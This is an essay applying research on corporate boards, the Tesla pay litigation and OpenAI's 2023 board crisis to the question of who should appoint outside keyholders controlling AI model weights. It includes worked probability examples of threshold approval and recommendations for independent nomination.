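The Chinese evidence appears to contradict the US evidence. Westphal found that directors gained seats by pleasing colleagues and avoiding confrontation, and von Meyerinck and colleagues found that outside directors who dismissed a chief executive lost shareholder support at their other companies. A likely reason for the difference is that Chinese companies must make dissent public. Shareholders, lenders and regulators can see who objected, and Jiang and colleagues found that dissent improved governance mainly through their responses. In a US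 boardroom, usually only management and the other directors know who objected, and they are the least likely to reward it.

But US shareholders withheld votes from directors who had dismissed a chief executive, even though dismissals are public. Shareholders may see a vote against a single proposal as vigilance but a dismissal as an admission that the board hired the wrong person. If so, public disclosure would help directors who object early more than those who wait until dismissal is the only remedy.

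The Chinese results can't be applied to the United States without adjustment. Directors in China who fear punishment by regulators may dissent to protect themselves, even if they don't want to restrain management. Having to object publicly may also make them more reluctant to oppose a sitting chair than American directors, who can object in private. Dissent could therefore rise more in China after the chair leaves.

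The explanation for that rise depends less on Chinese law. Anyone who owes a seat to one person and expects more favors from them has less reason to hold back after that person leaves. Researchers can't easily repeat the test on US boards because individual votes there are rarely public.

### Tesla's directors on trial

Lawsuits occasionally produce more detail about a board than any data set. In 2018, Tesla's board granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, share options worth up to $55.8 billion if the company met a series of targets. A shareholder sued Musk and six directors. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery heard five days of evidence, according to Baker Botts' *Practical Lessons for Directors After Court Rescinds Elon Musk's $55.8 Billion Award*. She cancelled the grant in *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024).

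Musk had deep personal connections with the people who negotiated his pay plan on Tesla's behalf, according to Quimbee's *Tornetta v. Musk*. He had known the chair of the pay committee for 15 years and another negotiator for 20. The court found that Musk controlled Tesla, at least for the pay package, although he owned only 21.9% of the shares. Its reasons included that stake, his standing as a "Superstar CEO" and his close ties to the directors who negotiated with him, according to Mondaq.

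The ruling also went beyond personal ties. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Orders Rescission of Compensation Award* (2024) explains that directors with a "controlled mindset" may lack independence even if their social, professional or financial ties wouldn't disqualify them. Such directors may be so used to deferring to someone that they don't think to really bargain. Researchers who count shared schools and past employers would miss this kind of deference, which resembles the obedience Fogel and colleagues had in mind when they compared directors to the volunteers in Milgram's experiments.

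Musk's pay plan at Tesla was 250 times as large as the median plan at comparable companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Case Lays Blueprint for Companies to Safeguard Executive Pay* (2024). The plan's maximum value was $55.8 billion, but its estimated value at the time of the grant was $2.6 billion because Musk would receive nothing unless Tesla met demanding targets.

Shareholders other than Musk had overwhelmingly approved the grant. Such a vote can shift the burden of proof to the shareholder who sues, but only if voters were fully informed. The court found that Tesla's proxy statement had misdescribed the negotiations, so Musk and the directors had to prove that the grant was fair, as Dechert explains. The court decided that they hadn't proved the price fair, but it didn't determine what an independent board would have paid.

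Tesla asked shareholders to vote again in June 2024, this time giving them the court's opinion. Katten notes that holders of a majority of the disinterested shares again voted for the grant, but the court refused to change its decision.

On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) restored the grant in full and awarded the shareholder $1 in damages. The justices reasoned that cancelling a contract should return both sides to where they started. They found this impossible because Musk had already worked for six years and met all the targets, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Tesla CEO Compensation Plan* (2025) explains.

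The appeal concerned the remedy. The Supreme Court did not address the findings on liability, including whether Musk controlled the company, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Pay Package*. It also left open the questions that the trial court's decisions had raised about directors' independence. The findings about the directors' ties to Musk therefore remain one judge's reading of the evidence.

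The trial evidence is consistent with the statistical studies that link close ties to generous pay. Its advantage over those studies is that lawyers could question the directors about how they had negotiated. But Tesla is a poor guide to the average board. Few chief executives are as famous as Musk or own a fifth of their company, and directors who defer to a large shareholder may be responding to the shareholder's voting power rather than to friendship. Shareholders also rarely sue over ordinary pay packages, so the cases that reach trial are likely to be extreme.

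The two shareholder votes cast some doubt on the idea that public scrutiny keeps directors from overpaying a chief executive who is their friend. Musk's pay was highly visible, yet most of the other shareholders supported it. By the second vote, they also knew what the court had found about the directors. But the company's value had risen greatly since the first vote, so they may have cared more about rewarding Musk's results than about who had set the terms. Fear of outrage can restrain directors only if shareholders are likely to be outraged, and they are less likely to be when the chief executive has made them rich.

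## What the evidence implies for keyholders appointed by an AI company's leadership

Outside keyholders remain a proposal, since no AI company is publicly known to need outsiders' consent before it uses, copies or changes its own model weights. Researchers can study directors, though, because thousands of companies have boards. That research is the nearest available guide to how keyholders appointed by a company's leaders would behave.

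### Who controls access to weights now

AI companies treat access to weights as an internal security matter. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving access only to people who need it, only for as long as they need it, and having a dedicated team monitor how each person uses it. Such a team can catch a rogue employee, but it is poorly placed to refuse the company's leaders because it works for the company.

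Commercial tools for locking weights also leave the model's builder in charge. In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE released a standard that keeps weights encrypted on a customer's computers until those computers pass a check. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the customer's system requests a one-time challenge from a key broker and returns signed evidence about its processors and software. The broker releases the decryption key only if the evidence matches conditions that the builder approved, which protects the builder from its customers. Outside keyholders would instead protect other people from the builder.

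The closest thing to outside consent so far was a trial by the UK government's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), they placed a model and a confidential set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that kept each side's secrets from the other. Each party could approve or deny the computations. Anthropic agreed to work with the institute but did not appoint the institute's staff. The trial covered one evaluation, which took less than two hours.

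Other schemes are mostly still proposals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists dividing a model's weights among different parties as an unsolved problem. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) presents a way to lock a model by withholding a small set of its most important weights as a key, and suggests that several stakeholders could hold that key under a threshold sharing scheme. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes hardware custody of weights as a partial solution that could make theft much harder.

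The proposals differ on who would hold the power to refuse. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), chips would encrypt weights during training, and an oversight body would decide whether to grant the key. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* describes an enclave whose voters could range from two organizations to a whole country. It points out that a model is still effectively closed if only two parties vote, and that almost no use would be denied if any two of millions of voters could approve it. An AI company that voluntarily set up a small group of keyholders would presumably choose them itself, as companies have chosen outside evaluators.

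### How AI companies chose their evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most capable models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first step was to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later in September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators.

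Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators in the arrangements they have announced since Amodei's essay. Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

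In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, office space and access to internal systems. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

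Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Like the stock exchanges' tests for directors, this standard concerns money and business ties, so evaluators can meet it no matter who appointed them. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

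On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose well but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

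A company can choose a strict evaluator, and an evaluator known for its independence would lose much of its value if it went easy on a client. But METR now works inside both companies, and an evaluator with so few clients risks losing much of its work if it offends one. Directors who want more board seats face a similar risk when chief executives control the nominations.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose several remedies in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and auditing firms. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and a separate body could withdraw the accreditation of those who did poor work. The paper also calls for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the company they audit. Its many contributors include staff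 of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so people at organizations that the companies later chose had already seen the danger.

Evaluators can embarrass a company by publishing what they find, but a keyholder could stop it from acting. An AI company's leaders would therefore have even more reason to care who the keyholders were.

### Which findings about directors carry over

The hardest thing a keyholder might have to do is refuse a rare, high-stakes request from the person who chose them. Some of the boardroom outcomes researchers have studied resemble such a refusal much more than others.

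| Outcome | How it compares with refusing a request | What studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissent | Very similar: an individual openly opposes the person who made the appointment | In China, independent directors dissented more after the chair who had appointed them left |
| Fraud | Similar: people go along with something improper, usually in secret | Fraud was more common where the chief executive had appointed more of the directors and top executives |
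| Dismissal | Fairly similar: rare and high-stakes, but a joint decision that ends the chief executive's job | Boards responded more strongly to poor results after chief executives lost formal control of nominations |
| Recovery of executives' pay | Somewhat similar: directors confront the chief executive, but usually over a policy that may never apply | Boards with more directors who had joined under the chief executive adopted such policies later |
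| Pay | Different: directors set it every year, can compromise, and can compare it with pay elsewhere | Higher where directors had ties to the chief executive or had joined under her |
| Investment | Very different: a business judgment on which honest directors often disagree | Slightly higher where more directors had joined under the chief executive, but not in every comparison |

For each of the three outcomes most like a keyholder's refusal, the evidence suggests that a leader's role in appointments weakens oversight. Research on these outcomes also came closest to separating appointment from friendship. Khanna, Kim and Lu, for example, found that fraud was linked to appointments but not to shared schools, employers or clubs. By contrast, some of the most careful work on pay concerns donations to directors' charities, so it is weak evidence about a stranger whom the leadership picks.

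The evidence gives good reason to expect some leniency from keyholders appointed by leadership, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would approve an improper request. None of these studies compares how two similar people respond to the same request when the leader chose one and someone else chose the other. The results on dissent, fraud and dismissal also have other possible explanations.

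### How a keyholder's job differs

Directors spend much of their time advising the chief executive, whereas a keyholder would have little advice to give. Most of the case for friendly directors therefore does not apply to keyholders, since the company would lose little useful advice by appointing a strict one.

In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive may withhold information from a strict board because an uninformed board is less likely to overrule her. Keyholders would also need information, but the leadership would have a stronger reason to provide it if keyholders refused every request they did not understand. The leadership would then have to explain a request to get it approved, though the explanation could still be false or selective. Keyholders who approve requests by default would lose this advantage.

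A director's failures can eventually show up in a company's share price, but a keyholder's may never come to light. If keyholders let a leader make a secret copy of a model, outsiders may learn nothing for years. Investors couldn't react, and researchers would have no equivalent of announcement returns or dismissal rates for comparing keyholders chosen by leadership with other keyholders. A strict keyholder would also find it hard to build a public reputation. Jiang and colleagues found that Chinese directors who dissented later gained board seats, but their dissent was public.

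Secrecy and urgency would probably make keyholders more likely to defer to the chief executive. Suppose a chief executive calls, says a foreign government is stealing the model, and asks keyholders to approve an emergency transfer within the hour. A keyholder who trusts her will probably approve, and one who doesn't will have little time to check her claim. By contrast, a director who doubts an acquisition can usually ask for another meeting.

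On the other hand, a keyholder only has to withhold approval to refuse a request, which is much simpler than dismissing a chief executive. Directors who dismiss one have to win over their colleagues, find a successor, manage the reaction of staff and investors, and perhaps admit that they hired the wrong person. Refusing one request also leaves the leader in office, so the keyholder need not treat it as a vote on the leader's career. Keyholders chosen by the leadership might therefore be more willing to oppose the leader than the studies of dismissals suggest.

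That advantage shrinks if leaders can keep asking. A dismissal needs to succeed only once, but keyholders who refuse a request may face it again a week later in different words. Threshold custody also lets a keyholder approve a request in the hope that others will refuse it.

### Seven keyholders and one improper request

To see how selection could affect the outcome, suppose seven people hold keys and the company needs four approvals to use the weights, so four refusals block a request. If the leadership makes an improper request, a keyholder it chose refuses with probability 0.4, and one chosen by someone else refuses with probability 0.9. These probabilities are invented, and the example assumes at first that each keyholder decides separately.

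If the leadership picked none of the seven, each approves the request with probability 0.1, and the request succeeds only if at least four approve. The chance of exactly four approvals is 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or about 0.26%, where 35 is the number of ways to choose four people from seven. Adding the chances of five, six and seven approvals brings the total to 0.27%, so the group blocks the request about 99.7% of the time.

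If the leadership picked four of the seven keyholders, the number of those four who must refuse depends on how many of the other three refuse.

| Refusals among the three other keyholders | Chance | Refusals needed among the four picks | Chance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | At least 1 | 87.0% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 24.3% | At least 2 | 52.5% | 12.8% |
| 1 | 2.7% | At least 3 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
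| 0 | 0.1% | All 4 | 2.6% | Less than 0.01% |

The last column adds up to about 77%. If the leadership picked all seven keyholders, each would refuse with probability 0.4, and blocking the request would take at least four refusals. The chances of exactly four, five, six and seven refusals are 19.4%, 7.7%, 1.7% and 0.2%, so the keyholders would block the request only 29% of the time.

People appointed by the same leader may not decide independently. They may know one another, hear the same explanation from the leader and wait to see what the others do. If the four picks act as a bloc, there is a 60% chance that they all approve, which gives the leadership the four approvals it needs whatever the other three keyholders do. The chance of blocking the request falls to 40%.

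Voting as a bloc can weaken the scheme more than mild leniency does. If four of the leadership's picks each refused a request with probability 0.8 and decided separately, the group would still block it about 99% of the time. If the same four voted as a bloc, the figure would fall to 80%.

The group is also much more likely to block a request if the leadership's picks can't approve it by themselves. With three picks who vote as a bloc and refuse with probability 0.4, the group blocks the request 79% of the time, almost twice as often as with a bloc of four. Requiring five approvals instead of four would have a similar effect, because a bloc of four would then need one more approval. The group would block the request 84% of the time.

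### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI's board faced a decision of this kind when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and it elected its own members, so no shareholders voted on them. Three of its six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

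Altman had been a leading member of the board since he helped found OpenAI in 2015, so he had a say in later appointments. As a private organization, OpenAI didn't have to disclose who had proposed each director. Others also influenced the board's membership. In 2017, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who headed Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined in 2021, the year Karnofsky left.

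Only Toner had joined this board after Altman became chief executive in 2019, so its co-option, the measure that Coles and colleagues devised, was low, at one in six. But that figure understates Altman's influence, because he was already on the board when D'Angelo and McCauley joined in 2018.

On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Directors can therefore act against a leader who had a say in their appointment. But one case can't show how often they would, and these outsiders were unusual because they held no equity in OpenAI and owed their duty to a non-profit mission.

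Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI's later board disputed her wider account of the dismissal. If she is right, a leader can weaken oversight by telling directors less, even when he can't rely on their support. Withholding information would weaken keyholders less than directors, but only if the company could not use the weights without asking them.

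Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever joined them and said he regretted his part. On November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board.

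Altman did not get everything he wanted, since he and Brockman stayed off the board at first and the new directors commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then regained his seat, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined the board with him. Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter and Adebayo Ogunlesi followed over the next year. In 2025, Simo became a senior executive under Altman and gave up her seat.

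When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the directors of the new for-profit company. After Summers resigned that November, the foundation's board had eight members. Only Altman and D'Angelo had been on the board that dismissed Altman. The other six joined later, so co-option was six in eight. This doesn't show that Altman picked the six. Taylor, for example, joined through a settlement with the departing directors. But Altman got his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

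Keyholders would be harder to overrule than a board in one respect, because employees who threaten to resign can force a board to rehire someone but can't decrypt weights without the keys. Employees could still press keyholders to approve a request or step down. If the leadership can then appoint the replacements, it can choose people who will agree, and the original refusal will only have delayed it.

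### The case for leadership involvement

An AI company's leaders know things about candidates that outsiders may not. Keyholders might need to know how the company trains, tests and deploys its models to judge a request, and relatively few people do. Poorly informed keyholders might refuse a proper request, such as one to urgently repair a dangerous fault.

Suppose that, in the same group of seven, a non-expert wrongly refuses 30% of proper requests and an expert 10%. Seven non-experts would block about 13% of proper requests. Replacing four of them with experts picked by the leadership would reduce that to about 2%. Seven experts chosen by someone else would block just 0.3%, without the leniency that comes from being picked by the leadership. The need for expertise therefore favors the leadership's picks only where nobody else can find or recognize experts.

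Security is a stronger reason to give the leadership some role in choosing keyholders. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the risks of giving outside evaluators deep access to models, including theft of the model, compromised login credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. Keyholders would attract spies and blackmailers for similar reasons. A threshold limits the harm that one compromised person can do, but a company would still reasonably object to a keyholder with close links to a rival or a hostile government.

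The government could vet keyholders instead of the company. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving AI developers more access to the US government's personnel vetting programs. Officials could exclude people who might refuse the government's requests, but government vetting would separate deciding whether someone is a security risk from deciding whether they are inconvenient to the company's leadership.

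Trust also matters because, for now, a company would adopt outside keyholders voluntarily. Leaders who distrusted the keyholders might refuse to set up the scheme, or might keep a spare copy of the weights outside it. This is a good reason to let leaders comment on candidates and perhaps choose one or two. The case for letting them choose enough keyholders to approve a request is weaker, because the scheme gives everyone else little protection if the keyholders can't refuse the leaders' requests.

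### Choosing the keyholders

It would be safest for keyholders to be nominated by people whom the leadership neither appoints nor can remove. Guo and Masulis found that boards grew stricter after independent directors took control of nominations, which supports this. But a company's own independent directors may not be independent enough for this role, because some may owe their seats to the chief executive. She would then have indirect influence over the keyholders they choose.

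Several outside institutions, such as a regulator, a university and a standards body, could each fill a seat. Keyholders chosen by different institutions would be less likely to act as a bloc than seven chosen by a single nominator. Each institution could still have its own interests. A university that receives large gifts from the company would be a poor choice, given what Cai, Xu and Yang found about donations to directors' charities.

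If the leadership does choose some keyholders, it should choose fewer than the number of approvals needed, preferably at least two fewer. If it chose three of seven keyholders and four approvals were needed, it would have to persuade only one other person. The limit should also count people the leadership suggested informally, because a private suggestion can create the same sense of obligation as a formal nomination.

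A right to reject candidates needs limits too. Bedford and colleagues found that companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to appoint accounting experts to the audit committee, even under rules that kept those executives off the nominating committee. An AI company's leaders could similarly reject demanding candidates for keyholder one by one until they reached an agreeable one. This would be harder if they had to give a specific security reason for each objection and an outside body judged it.

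Reappointment may matter as much to a keyholder's independence as the first appointment. Ma and Khanna found that Chinese directors became more willing to dissent shortly before a chair left, when they had less to gain from the chair's goodwill. A keyholder who hopes for another term, or for a job at the company, has a similar reason to please its leadership. A single fixed term, followed by a period in which the company can't hire the former keyholder, would reduce that incentive. The leadership should also have no power to dismiss keyholders or enlarge the group, since it could use either to get around a refusal.

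Keyholders picked by a departing chief executive do not owe their positions to her successor, so they may be stricter with him than with her. But they may also remain loyal to her and refuse his legitimate requests. If he can replace them all when he arrives, he will soon face only keyholders he chose. Staggered terms would prevent that. If seven keyholders served seven-year terms, with one vacancy each year, even a leader who filled every vacancy would need four years to choose a majority of four.

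Search firms could find candidates whom the leadership doesn't already know, but they would have the same reason to please management as when they recruit directors. Whoever nominates the keyholders should therefore hire and pay the firm, write the selection criteria, and avoid any firm that also recruits executives for the AI company.

While memories are fresh, the nominators should record everyone who suggested a candidate or was asked to assess one. They should also record which candidates dropped out and who objected to them, because this would help reveal a leader who blocks only the strict candidates.

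Publishing the record would not be enough. Most US companies ignore the SEC's rule on disclosing who recommended a new director, and keyholders would have no shareholders to vote them out. Their names might have to stay secret so that thieves and foreign governments couldn't target them.

Disclosure might also make some keyholders more lenient, as it seemed to do with the chief executive's friends in Rose and colleagues' experiment. The record would be more useful to an outside body with the power to enforce the limit on leadership picks. That body could see the names in confidence and reject an appointment before the appointee received a key.
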